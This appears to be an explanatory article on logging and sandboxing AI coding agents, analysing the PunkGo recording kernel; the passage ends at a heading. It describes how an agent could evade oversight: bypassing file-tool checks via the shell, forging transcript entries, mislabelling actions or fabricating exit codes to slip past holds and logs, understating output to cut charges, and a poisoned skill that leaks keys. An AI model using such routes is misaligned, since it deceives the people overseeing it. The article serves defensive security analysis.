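# Recording and containing AI agent actions: who is responsible for the sandbox

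## What is the difference between recording an agent's action and containing it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on a computer or network. Recording an agent's action means keeping an account of it that people can read later. Containing the action means setting limits, before it starts, on what the running code can read, change or reach. An environment that sets these limits is called a sandbox. Many agent products offer some recording and some containment, but these are separate features, and a system can have either without the other.

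### A package installer, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The test needs a missing library, so the agent runs a package installer. The installer automatically runs a script included in the package, and the script looks for the developer's cloud credentials file and tries to send its contents to a remote server.

One such attack came on 11 July 2026, when a malicious version of jscrambler appeared on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Its "preinstall hook", a script that runs before the installation proper, unpacked and started a program that collected cloud credentials, browser data and the configuration files of AI coding tools (SC Media, *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer*, 2026). This happened even if nobody used the package after installing it. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent,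 2026) reports a related wave of attacks across 323 packages, in which the hooks took credentials even from people who cancelled the install once the hook had started.

In the example, the agent's command passes through several layers. The model only produces text, and software called the harness acts on it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, the history and the descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a structured reply, and the harness extracts a tool name and arguments from it. The harness then executes the call, adds the output to the list of messages and calls the model again. Here it receives a request to run one shell command, starts a shell and waits.

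The rest happens in the operating system. The shell starts the installer, which starts the hook. To open a file or a connection, each must send a request to the operating-system kernel, the core of Linux, Windows or macOS that controls memory, files, devices and processes. The kernel checks the request against the permissions of the developer's account. That account can read the credentials file, so the hook can too. The model's request did not include that read, and the harness gets back only an exit code and whatever the installer prints.

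If the harness's log is the only protection, it will record the install command, when it ran and its result. It will not record the theft of the credentials, because that was never a tool call. A log kept by the operating system could record the file being opened, but Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History* that such logs work at the level of single system calls and cannot tie them to what an agent was doing. In both cases the credentials are stolen before anyone reads the log. A log is still worth having, because when news of the bad package breaks, the developer can find out whether and when the agent installed it, and therefore which keys to revoke.

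With a sandbox and no log, the outcome depends on how the sandbox is configured. If it does not contain the credentials file, and if egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox) can reach only the package registry, the package's install hook finds no credentials and has no obvious place to send data. A sandbox that includes the developer's whole home directory and has an open network connection would prevent very little. Even with a well-configured sandbox, the developer may never learn of the attempt. The test passes, the package stays in the project's dependencies, and the hook runs again when the next colleague installs the project outside a sandbox.

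Having both a log and a sandbox keeps the credentials safe and lets the developer find a refused connection beside the install command that led to it. The refused connection only appears there if the log includes events from the sandbox. Without them, the harness log would record only a successful install.

### Four jobs, and the parties that might do them

Four different jobs come up in this example, and accounts of agent security often run them together.

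| Job | In the installer example | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an action is allowed | The harness applies a rule, or the developer approves the install command | Every command the model produces goes ahead |
| Carrying the action out | The harness starts a shell; the operating system runs the installer and its hook | Nothing is installed and the test still fails |
| Limiting what the action can reach | A sandbox leaves out the credentials file and blocks unknown servers | The hook has all the developer's permissions |
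| Recording the action | A log keeps the command, its result and any refused connection | Nobody can reconstruct what happened |

People most often confuse deciding whether an agent may run a command with limiting what that command can do. A person deciding whether to approve a command judges the request as written. "Install this library" looks reasonable, but the developer who approves it also approves an install hook they know nothing about. A limit applies to whatever the code does when it runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of agent design by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), treats sandboxing, human approval, permissions and logging as separate dimensions of a harness. Yet under sandboxing it discusses both the isolated cloud machines of OpenAI's Codex and the graduated permission modes of Anthropic's Claude Code. A permission mode determines which commands need a person's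 consent, but it does not limit what a command can reach once approved.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found the same gap by experiment in three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). They ran each agent in a fresh container and checked where its boundaries held. The checks on file access applied only within individual tools, not across the whole process, so an agent could use the shell to make a write that the file tool had correctly blocked.

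Several parties could do these jobs. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. In the example that is the developer, and in a company it may be a separate team. In Zhang's PunkGo, a program that logs agent actions without running them, an "actor" is any human or agent that performs an action and submits it for recording.

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a given security claim to hold. For the claim "the hook cannot read the credentials", it includes the sandbox and the operating-system kernel, and should not include the model. For the claim "nobody has altered the log", it includes the program that writes the log and the storage beneath it. A system can therefore support the claim about the log well without supporting the claim about the credentials at all.

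The word "kernel" is confusing here. PunkGo is called a kernel because it is the trusted core of its own design, but it runs as an ordinary process on top of the operating system, as a text editor does. Zhang describes it as "a *committer*, not an executor". "Recording kernel" is a clearer name for such a program. When the hook opens the credentials file, its request goes to the operating-system kernel without passing through a recording kernel.

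### The reference monitor

The standard test for whether a control can be relied on comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel report. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. Until then, protecting a computer had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from it. The report addressed the harder case of a malicious user who is authorized to use the machine. The installer's hook is in a similar position because it runs inside a legitimate session with legitimate permissions.

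Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. It stands between subjects, such as users and programs, and objects, such as files and devices, and checks every access against a list of what each subject may do to each object. Any working version of it has to meet three requirements:

- It must always be invoked. If the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
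- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that someone can alter has no validity.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

The report applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a sort of reference monitor. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and it mostly ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

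Agent controls have the same problem. Li and colleagues graded common defences by Anderson's criteria. Rules written into the model's prompt met none of the criteria, because the model may not follow the rules, text from a web page or a file can override them, and nobody can check their effect in advance. Sandboxes on the host machine met all three, but that grade looks generous. Li and colleagues take "verifiable" to mean that people can check the policy beforehand, whereas Anderson wanted the mechanism itself to be small, and a sandbox that relies on all of Linux depends on something much larger than GCOS III.

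A reference monitor also enforces a policy without supplying one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk AI actions, makes this point and separates the untrusted party that proposes an action from the trusted decision to enforce. Someone still has to write the policy, such as a rule that an installer may not access cloud credentials.

### The confinement problem

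Access checks don't control where data goes after an agent is allowed to read it. For example, if the agent needs the credentials to run a test against a real cloud service, the monitor rightly allows the read, but the agent could then send them somewhere unsafe.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even when every access check works, the program can harm the customer in two ways. It may do its job badly, which leaves the wrong output as evidence, or it may leak the data to the program's owner, generally without any sign. The confinement problem is how to constrain a program so that it cannot leak. This matters for logs because the installer's output shows when a library breaks the test, but not when a library copies a key and then works perfectly.

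Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He rejected it as impractical because a program can do little without the operating system (which he calls the "supervisor"). His workable rule, transitivity, is that any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. In the example, confining the installer achieves nothing unless the hook it starts is under the same limits.

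Even then, the trusted part may still let data through. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Data can leave through storage that another program can read later. It can leave through legitimate channels, such as, in his example, the bill for the service, which the owner has to see. And it can leave through covert channels, which were not meant for communication, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. The installer's connection to the package registry is a legitimate channel, but the requests the installer has to send over it can carry information. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he allowed that a customer might settle for limiting how much can leak. In practice, sandboxes for agents are a similar compromise.

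### A log written by the program it describes

Anderson's requirements were written for access checks, but they also apply to logs. A log is reliable evidence only if it records every relevant event and the program it describes cannot alter it. Agent logs usually meet neither condition.

The harness's record is incomplete because it covers only what passes through the harness, and the hook's read of the credentials file does not. Events that do pass through can also go missing. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing agents' records with a separate ledger kept outside the harness. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, and each record still looked complete.

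The harness usually runs under the same user account as the commands it starts, so those commands can edit its log file. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents they tested accepted a forged entry in the saved transcript as a user message when resuming a session. Pirch and colleagues succeeded in tampering with the logs of three of the four general-purpose assistants whose logs they tried to alter: OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw.

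Sealing a log with a hash chain makes later edits detectable, because each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider, then made aider write false records, leaving out a model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because it can detect changes made after an entry is written but not whether the entry was accurate in the first place.

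Alterations to a log are much easier to detect when a second writer, outside the harness, also keeps a record. On runs for which Dai and colleagues had fixed every rule in advance, comparing the harness's record with the outside ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. However, in all sixteen agent frameworks they audited, the harness was the only writer. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) likewise takes its test evidence from channels the agents cannot manipulate. Recording therefore depends partly on containment, because a log that the agent's commands can reach is weak evidence. *Auditable Agents* (2026) goes further and treats basic security as a precondition for any trustworthy record of actions.

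### Who is able, and who has the job

The harness is well placed to decide on commands and run them, and it can record whatever passes through it. But it cannot limit what an install hook does by inspecting tool calls. That requires a mechanism beneath the installer, in the operating system or a virtual machine, and somebody has to turn it on and configure it. An operator with the skill and sufficient rights over the machine can do this. The company that makes the harness can do it for everyone by shipping a sandbox that is on by default.

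Zhang's paper assigns sandboxing to the actor and leaves example sandboxes built on Docker containers or Firecracker microVMs (small, fast-starting virtual machines) to future work. In the installer example, the actor is the agent, which the paper treats as untrusted. If "agent" includes the harness, it can start a sandbox before it runs a command, but then the people who wrote or configured the harness did the containing, and "the actor" does not identify them. Responsibility for each of the four jobs therefore depends on both which party is able to do it and which party a design, a contract or a law has assigned it to.

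## How does a kernel that records actions but never runs them work?

An agent runs a command itself, then sends PunkGo a description of the command and its result. PunkGo checks the description against a set of rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Zhang's February 2026 paper describes the design and reports measurements of version 0.2.1, which is written in Rust. The newest release at the end of May 2026 was 0.5.1, according to PunkGo's project page. The basic design has stayed the same, but the developers have changed the prices of actions and added digital signatures.

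### The Right to History

Zhang's paper is about people who run agents on their own computers. A company that runs agents in its cloud can keep a central log of what they do. On a personal machine, no provider keeps one, so it is unclear who guarantees that records exist, are complete and stay unaltered. Zhang proposes a "Right to History", which entitles individuals to a verifiable, tamper-evident record of every agent action on their own hardware. A log is tamper-evident if someone who holds an earlier fingerprint of it can detect later changes or deletions.

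The argument builds on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's work on information ethics. People already have a right to see data that organisations hold about them, and Zhang argues that they should also have a right to see what agents did on their behalf. The analogy is loose because a right of access normally obliges someone else to disclose records, while on a personal machine the user already holds whatever records exist. In practice the right works as a requirement on software, and Zhang calls it "an architectural commitment".

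PunkGo's whitepaper, a one-page statement of the project's principles, defines the right differently. There, any actor, human or agent, has the right to spend energy on actions and leave "an indelible trace". The paper's version is a right to know what an agent did, and only that version has much to do with holding agents to account.

### Layers and actions

The design has three layers. In the client layer, a person gives instructions, approves requests and browses the history, possibly from another device through a messaging protocol such as Matrix. The agent layer does the model's reasoning, calls tools and runs commands. The kernel layer keeps the log and the energy accounts, checks submissions and produces proofs. Of the three, only the kernel layer is in Zhang's trusted computing base, so the software that runs the commands counts as untrusted.

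PunkGo supplies an adapter, punkgo-jack, that submits actions to the kernel for coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. The adapter attaches to the agent's hooks, which are points at which the harness calls an outside program, for example when the agent uses a tool. (These are unrelated to package install hooks.) It turns each event into an action and sends it to the kernel. If the kernel is not running, the adapter tries to start it, and if that fails, it stores the events and submits them later.

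Every action has five parts: an actor, an action type, a target, a payload and a timestamp. The target is a name such as `workspace/docs/readme`, and the payload contains the details. There are four action types:

- *Observe* records that an actor read something.
- *Create* sets up a new actor or a new authorization.
- *Mutate* records a change, such as an edit to a file.
- *Execute* records the result of a command.

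In Zhang's formal model, the system changes only when an actor takes an action. If S is the state, E the actor's energy balance and A an action, then the new state is S′ = f(S, A, E) and the new balance is E′ = E − cost(A). The kernel is the only committer, meaning the only program that can turn an action into a log entry, and it handles actions one at a time, so all entries have a single order. A system with several committers would first need a way to establish that order, which Zhang leaves for later work.

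### Who runs the command

Despite its name, an execute action does not make the kernel execute anything. The actor runs the command beforehand and submits the result. The payload consists mostly of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. PunkGo uses SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. An execute payload must contain four fields:

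| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `input_oid` | Hash of the input: the command, its arguments, the environment variables and the working directory |
| `output_oid` | Hash of the output, including error messages |
| `exit_code` | The number that the process returned when it ended |
| `artifact_hash` | Hash of the raw output bytes |

The actor can also state the size of the output in a field called `output_bytes`. The kernel checks that the required fields are present and that the hashes have the right form. It does not check whether the hashes correspond to any real content, so the entry is the actor's claim about what happened. The kernel does not store the content either. In the installer example, the log would contain a hash of what the installer printed, and somebody else would have to keep the text for anyone to read it later.

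This is what Zhang means by calling the kernel a "committer, not an executor". On containment, the paper states: "Execution environment management (sandboxing, working directory isolation, timeout enforcement) is the actor's responsibility." According to PunkGo's documentation, version 0.2.0 introduced this arrangement, replacing an earlier provision on execution.

Zhang says the kernel doesn't run commands so that it can treat mutate and execute actions the same way. The actor edits the file or runs the command, then submits a description of the edit or the result. A kernel that launched commands would need extra machinery for just one of the four action types.

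Zhang also values independence from any one platform. The paper compares PunkGo with eBPF, which many monitoring tools use to run small, restricted programs inside the Linux kernel. eBPF exists only on Linux, and its programs cannot pause to wait for a person's decision. PunkGo runs as an ordinary process, so it can also work on Windows or macOS. Zhang makes this point about recording, but it applies at least as strongly to sandboxing, since each operating system confines programs in its own way.

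Both are decent reasons for keeping the sandbox out of the kernel, but neither is a reason to expect an untrusted actor to set one up. Zhang listed example sandboxes as future work, but none had appeared in PunkGo's public repositories by late July 2026. Those repositories included the kernel, the adapter, a monitoring dashboard and a personality quiz.

### The seven steps

Suppose the developer's agent has installed the missing library, the installer has printed 10,240 bytes of output, and the agent now submits an execute action. The kernel processes it in a fixed order:

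1. **Validate.** The kernel checks that the actor exists and is active, that its permissions cover this target and action type, and that the agent has a current authorization.
2. **Quote.** It calculates the price in PunkGo's unit of account, energy. Under the paper's formula the price is 65.
3. **Reserve.** It locks 65 units so that no other action can spend them, or refuses if too few are available.
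4. **Validate payload.** It checks the form of the hashes and the exit code.
5. **Settle.** It marks the locked energy as spent.
6. **Append.** It writes the event to the log, computes the event's hash and adds the hash to a tree of hashes.
7. **Receipt.** It returns the event's identifier, its position in the log and its hash.

If any step fails, the process ends and the kernel writes nothing to the log. In an execute action, the installer has already run when the agent submits the result, so if the submission is rejected, the log has no record of a command that took full effect.

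Security logs usually include failed attempts because they can reveal someone probing for weaknesses. PunkGo doesn't log rejected actions, and Zhang defends this choice by arguing that each attempt uses energy, which limits probing. But the kernel rejects an out-of-bounds action during validation, before it has quoted or reserved any energy, so the attempt uses none. Zhang mentions logging rejections as an optional extension, and an operator trying to notice a misbehaving agent would probably want it.

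### Permissions and envelopes

PunkGo denies write access by default. Each actor has a list of writable targets, which pairs name patterns with action types, and the kernel rejects any state-changing action that doesn't match an entry. For example, an agent might be allowed to mutate only `workspace/docs/*`. Observe actions need no permission. Only the root actor, which starts with permission for everything, can write to names that begin with `system/` or `ledger/`.

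These are permissions to make log entries. The kernel does not intercept file operations, so an agent with permission for `workspace/docs/*` can still edit any file the operating system lets it edit. The kernel can only refuse to log the edit. In a caption to the architecture diagram, Zhang writes that agents "cannot directly access system resources", but that is true only if something outside PunkGo, such as a sandbox, blocks their access. In Anderson's terms, PunkGo is a reference monitor only for its own log.

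An agent also needs an envelope, a temporary authorization, before it can submit anything other than an observe action. An envelope specifies the targets and action types it covers, an energy budget and, optionally, an expiry time. It can also require regular reports. In a test in PunkGo 0.5.0's code, an envelope requires a report every 500 units of energy, and an agent that has spent 490 triggers one when its next action uses 15. The envelope expires when its budget runs out.

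Only people can create agents, but an agent can pass part of its authority to another existing agent by issuing it a smaller envelope. The kernel accepts the new envelope only if its targets, action types and budget all fit within what remains of the original, so authority can only shrink as agents delegate.

### The energy budget

Energy in PunkGo is a bookkeeping unit, which Zhang compares to the limits an operating system puts on processor time. It stops one agent from flooding the log, and requests for human approval use some of it up. The kernel produces energy at a rate λ, which represents the machine's computing power and is set in a configuration file. In an interval of length Δt, the kernel produces λ·Δt units and divides them among actors in proportion to their shares. If an interval yields 100 units and two agents have shares of 3 and 1, they receive 75 and 25. In version 0.4.0,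 only agents receive energy this way, and people get a single initial balance.

In the paper, an observe action is free, a create action costs 10 units and a mutate action costs 15. An execute action costs 25 units plus the output size in bytes divided by 256, rounded down. For the installer's 10,240 bytes of output this gives

25 + 10,240 / 256 = 25 + 40 = 65.

Version 0.5.0 of PunkGo's code has since added a charge for writing each action's log entry, equal to 1 unit plus 1 for each full 1,024 bytes of payload. An execute payload is a few hundred bytes of hashes, so the installer action now takes 66 units instead of 65. Observe actions, which used to take none, now take at least 1. The developers want the charge to discourage people from putting large content in the log. PunkGo's architecture document for the same version still lists the old amounts.

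The charge for output relies on the agent's honesty, because the agent reports the output size itself. The field is optional and the code treats a missing value as zero, so an agent that leaves it out is charged 26 units instead of 66 for the same installation. The base charge still limits how many entries a dishonest agent can make.

### Holding an action for a person

An envelope can contain hold rules that specify which actions need a person's decision, such as every execute action on `external/*`. When an action matches a rule, the kernel calculates its price, reserves that amount, writes a hold request to the log and tells the agent that the action is on hold. The agent can continue with other actions while it waits. If the envelope sets a time limit and nobody answers before it expires, the kernel treats the action as rejected.

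If the person approves, the kernel submits the original action again, with markers that prevent a second hold or a double charge. It also checks the agent's permissions again, because they may have changed while the person was deciding. If the person rejects the action, the agent loses 20% of the reserved energy, rounded up, and gets the rest back. Using the paper's figure of 65 units for the installer action, the agent would lose 13.

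Zhang justifies the charge by the work the kernel does before someone rejects an action. It has already checked the action, calculated its full charge and logged the request, which Zhang estimates is 15–25% of the work a typical action takes. Without a charge, an agent could freely test the limits of its authority or tie up energy with endless requests. Charging the full amount would punish agents for asking. Operators can change the rate, and Zhang has not worked out which rate would be best against an agent that tries to game the system.

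When the kernel holds an execute action for a person's approval, an agent that follows the format has already run the command. If the person approves, the kernel resubmits the original payload, and an execute payload passes only if it already contains an exit code and an output hash. The person is therefore deciding whether the result goes into the log, although the developers' comments in the code describe the hold as taking effect "before execution". To get permission in advance, the agent would have to submit its plan as some other type of action and wait for the answer, which the kernel cannot force it to do.

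### The Merkle tree

Checking a hash chain means working through its entries one by one. Zhang uses a Merkle tree instead, which allows much shorter proofs. The same structure underlies Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

With eight log entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
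        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The bottom row contains the hash of each entry. The kernel joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Before hashing, it puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Changing entry 3 changes h3, h34, h1234 and the root.

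An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose someone has entry 3 and a root they trust. The proof consists of three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. They hash entry 3 to get h3, combine h3 with h4 to get h34, combine h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combine h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the trusted root, entry 3 is in the log at that position. They can check this without the other seven entries.

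A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the shorter one. Suppose the verifier saved the root when the log had six entries. The proof consists of h1234, h56 and h78. The verifier first checks that h1234 and h56 produce the saved root. It then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and checks that h1234 and h5678 produce the new root. If both match, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the first six entries.

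Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 10,000 entries needs up to 14 hashes, or 448 bytes at 32 bytes each, because 13 levels hold only 2¹³ = 8,192 entries and 14 hold 16,384. For a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes.

The kernel saves the root and the size of the log in a checkpoint. Zhang describes these checkpoints as signed, but the code that creates them in PunkGo version 0.2.7 (*audit.rs*) attaches no signature. The developers added signatures in version 0.5.0, using a key that the kernel generates on the same machine. The adapter can also send checkpoints to an outside timestamping service, by default at most once every five minutes. A timestamp shows that a checkpoint existed by a certain time. According to PunkGo's documentation, someone with full control of the machine could still rebuild the whole tree. The proofs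 are therefore most useful when someone else has kept an earlier root.

### Tests and measurements

Zhang tested version 0.2.1 on one desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-14700K processor, 64 GB of memory and Windows 11. The paper defines five invariants, properties that should hold at all times, and Zhang designed a test for each:

| Invariant | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only: existing entries never change | Submit 5 actions, then alter the third directly in the database | The altered entry failed its inclusion proof |
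| Completeness: every permitted action with enough energy gets an entry | Submit 20 actions, 5 of them out of bounds | 15 entries, and none for the other 5 |
| Integrity: the root always matches the log | Check 10 entries with separate verification software, then add 5 more | All 10 inclusion proofs and the consistency proof passed |
| Boundary enforcement: out-of-bounds actions get no entry | Try 7 cases, including forbidden targets and action types | All 7 came out as expected |
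| Energy conservation: no balance falls below zero | Submit 15-unit mutate actions on a budget of 100 | Six succeeded, leaving 10 units, and the kernel refused the seventh |

These tests are fairly light. Each took a tenth of a second or less and covered cases Zhang had chosen, so they mainly confirm that the code follows the design. In the append-only test, the edit to the database succeeded and the proof exposed it afterwards. Zhang also sketches a proof for each invariant, but none has been checked by computer.

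The kernel adds little delay. Over 200 runs of each action type, the median time was 0.67 milliseconds for observe actions and about 1.3 milliseconds for the others. The slowest action took 15.5 milliseconds. In five-second runs, the kernel handled between 392 and 450 actions a second, depending on the type. Putting an action on hold took a median of 0.75 milliseconds, and completing an approved one took 2.2 milliseconds, not counting the time the person took to decide. Zhang ran that test only eight times.

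Producing proofs is much slower than it needs to be:

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof | Median time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 128 bytes | 0.03 ms |
| 100 | 7 | 224 bytes | 0.16 ms |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes | 1.4 ms |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes | 19.3 ms |

The proofs grow slowly, but the time to produce one grows roughly in proportion to the log's length, because the kernel loads every stored hash before selecting the few it needs. It also loads every hash whenever it adds an entry, since each new entry gets a new checkpoint, so the total work of filling a log grows with the square of its length. Zhang tried to run the benchmark with 100,000 entries and found it impractical. Loading only the necessary hashes would solve the problem, and Zhang names this as the most important improvement for scaling. The project's summary of changes up to version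 0.5.1 does not include this change.

The same flaw affects how to interpret the speed figures, because Zhang ran every benchmark on a fresh database. At 1.3 milliseconds per action, the kernel should process about 770 actions a second, but it processed around 400 in runs that left some 2,000 entries in the log. Having to load more hashes as the log grew may explain part of that gap. Zhang expects a personal agent to take a few hundred to a few thousand actions a day. At 1,000 a day, the log would reach 10,000 entries in ten days, and in a little over three months it would reach the size at which Zhang abandoned the benchmark.

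## What can a record of this kind prove, and what can it miss?

Zhang writes in the PunkGo paper that the kernel "records what agents claim to have done", which may differ from what took place. The documentation for PunkGo's adapter makes a stronger claim, that "PunkGo proves what actually happened". A reader who has a root they trust can establish that the kernel accepted a certain description and that nobody has changed it since. But the record doesn't show whether the description is true or whether other things happened that nobody described.

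### What "complete" covers

The Right to History is a right to a record of every agent action. The completeness invariant meant to secure it covers only permitted actions with enough energy. An "action" here is a description that an actor has submitted, so the guarantee begins at submission.

Even for submitted actions, the wording is slightly too strong. An execute submission with a badly formed hash can meet both conditions but fail the payload check, and it then gets no entry because a failed step leaves the log unchanged. Zhang's proof sketch does not cover this case, but adding one more condition would fix the wording.

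A complete record of the well-formed submissions that reach the kernel is still useful. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, with no attacker involved, an audit ledger silently lost 9.66% of records when two writers used it at once and 31.32% when eight did. PunkGo's single committer takes actions one at a time, which should prevent this kind of loss. But when the kernel is down, the adapter keeps events in an ordinary file until it can submit them, and the Merkle tree does not protect them while they wait.

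### An edit outside the permitted targets

Suppose an agent has permission to change only `workspace/docs/*`, but it edits `workspace/deploy.yaml`, which controls how the project goes live. The operating system allows the edit because the agent runs under the developer's account. The agent then reports exactly what it did. PunkGo rejects the report because the file is outside the agent's permissions, and it logs nothing, even though the file stays changed.

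The kernel would have accepted a false report that named `workspace/docs/readme` as the target, because it does not compare the name with any real file. The agent could also have described the edit as an observe action, a type that PunkGo's code exempts from boundary checks.

PunkGo's kernel admits only changes labelled as within bounds, so the log will look clean whether or not the agent broke the rules. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that one authenticated record of a forbidden action, together with a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do, can refute the claim that the agent complied. But supporting that claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation. PunkGo's log does not meet this standard, and the kernel also discards out-of-bounds reports that could have refuted the claim.

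Zhang argues that energy limits probing. The argument works for held actions, where a rejection uses energy, but fails for out-of-bounds reports, because the kernel rejects them before deducting any.

The paper's optional extension would log rejections as observe entries without deducting energy. That would preserve the evidence, but it would also let a misbehaving agent flood the log, which the energy system is meant to prevent. Deducting a small amount of energy for each rejection would make more sense.

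### An action that nobody submits

An action can more easily go unreported when the agent itself has to report it. With Claude Code and Cursor, the harness's hooks send tool calls to PunkGo, so the model cannot omit one by failing to report it. For custom agents, PunkGo offers a logging tool that the agent calls directly, so an action is recorded only if the agent, which is the untrusted party, calls the tool.

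Hooks do not capture what happens below the tool call. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a poisoned "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. The skill checks citations, and the attacker has added an instruction to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server, then checks the citations as expected. The agent's own log shows one command, which finished successfully. The system calls show an upload program opening a private key and then connecting to the server.

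PunkGo's adapter would submit the same single command, with the correct exit code and output hash. The entry would be true but would omit the theft. Nobody would have lied, since the agent itself has no information about what the script did.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in harmless runs. In one that Bühler's team recorded, an agent used a few lines of Python to look up seven paper titles. The agent's log showed one action, while the system record showed 35 connections to the Crossref database. PunkGo's log would also include little of what the lookups returned, because the adapter keeps only the exit code of a tool's output unless the user turns on full capture.

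### A hold on a command

A valid execute submission already contains the command's result, so an agent that follows the format can only ask for approval after the run.

The agent can ask for approval before running the command by leaving out the exit code and the output hash. The kernel will place the hold, because it applies hold rules in the first step and does not check the payload until the fourth. But when the person approves, the kernel resubmits the original payload, finds no exit code and rejects it. If the agent then runs the command and submits the real result, that submission matches the same hold rule and needs a second approval.

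The agent could instead invent an exit code and some hashes in the right format. On approval, the kernel would log them as the result of a command that has not yet run. So the design offers approval after the command has run, approval that has no effect, or approval of a made-up result. Most people would expect a hold to pause a command until someone approves it and then let it run, which this design does not do.

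Hold rules also depend on how the agent labels its actions. PunkGo's code matches a rule against the target name and action type, and ignores the command. A rule for `external/*` therefore catches an action submitted as `external/api` but misses the same command submitted under `workspace/build`, a target the agent may well have permission to use.

A hold does come before the action when the action takes place only inside PunkGo, such as one agent issuing an envelope to another. The kernel makes that change itself, so it can wait for approval. For a shell command, the harness has to wait for approval before it starts the shell.

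### The comparison with Certificate Transparency

Zhang accepts that the log contains claims and argues that the same is true of Certificate Transparency. Its public logs record the certificates issued by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. The logs don't check whether the certificates' contents are correct, but they are still useful. By analogy, PunkGo is useful because it records who claimed what, when and under what authorization, so that people can settle disputes later.

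The analogy with certificate logs works for the Merkle tree but much less well for everything around it. A wrongly issued certificate is itself the dangerous object and carries the authority's signature, so once it is logged, the log contains the proof. A PunkGo entry only describes something that happened elsewhere. PunkGo's code also gives each action a field for the actor's name but none for a signature, so an entry cannot by itself prove which program submitted it.

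Certificate Transparency also relies on outsiders who have their own reasons to check. Major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging, so an authority gains little by skipping the log. Nothing on a personal computer rejects unlogged edits in this way, so they work as well as logged ones. Website owners, or services they hire, also search the logs for certificates issued in their names, and they know which ones they requested. An agent's user, by contrast, reads the log because they don't know what the agent did.

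Outsiders can also compare roots to catch a log operator who shows different histories to different people. Zhang notes that this takes at least two independent verifiers, which PunkGo's usual setting of one user on one machine lacks. A freelancer could get part of the benefit by sending each day's root to a client. The client still could not tell whether the entries were true, but the freelancer could no longer change them unnoticed.

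### Who can rewrite the log

Anyone can recompute the hashes in a Merkle tree. Someone with root access (full administrative control of the machine) can stop the kernel, delete an entry from the database, recompute the tree and sign the tree's new root with the key stored on the machine. Every inclusion proof then passes, because it checks an entry against the new root, which matches the altered log. The change can be detected only if someone elsewhere has kept an old root, because no valid consistency proof can connect that root to the new tree.

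Zhang leaves this attacker out of scope. The paper's guarantees apply to agents without special privileges, which Zhang assumes will attack through the kernel's own interface. But PunkGo stores its state in the user's home directory by default, and coding agents usually run with the user's privileges. Unless the operator runs the kernel under a separate account or sandboxes the agent, the agent can probably change the database files there without root access. The append-only guarantee against agents therefore needs containment that PunkGo does not supply.

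According to the documentation for version 0.4.0 of PunkGo, the log was adequate for people who trust their own hardware but not for audit by outsiders who do not. The adapter's page now suggests giving the proofs to an auditor. The signatures added since then do not protect against someone who has the key. Outside timestamps help because nobody can backdate one for a rebuilt tree, but the gaps between them leave recent entries exposed. The adapter also stores the timestamps on the same machine as the log, so someone rewriting the log could delete the old ones too. An auditor who had never seen them would find only a suspicious gap.

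As a remedy, Zhang proposes running the kernel in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The paper adds remote attestation, which lets an outsider confirm what program is running there, and copies of roots kept elsewhere. Together these would make a rewrite much harder to hide, but the machine's owner could still switch the kernel off while an agent works. The hardware would also protect a false report just as well as a true one, so it does not help in any of the three cases above.

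### Checking claims against the machine

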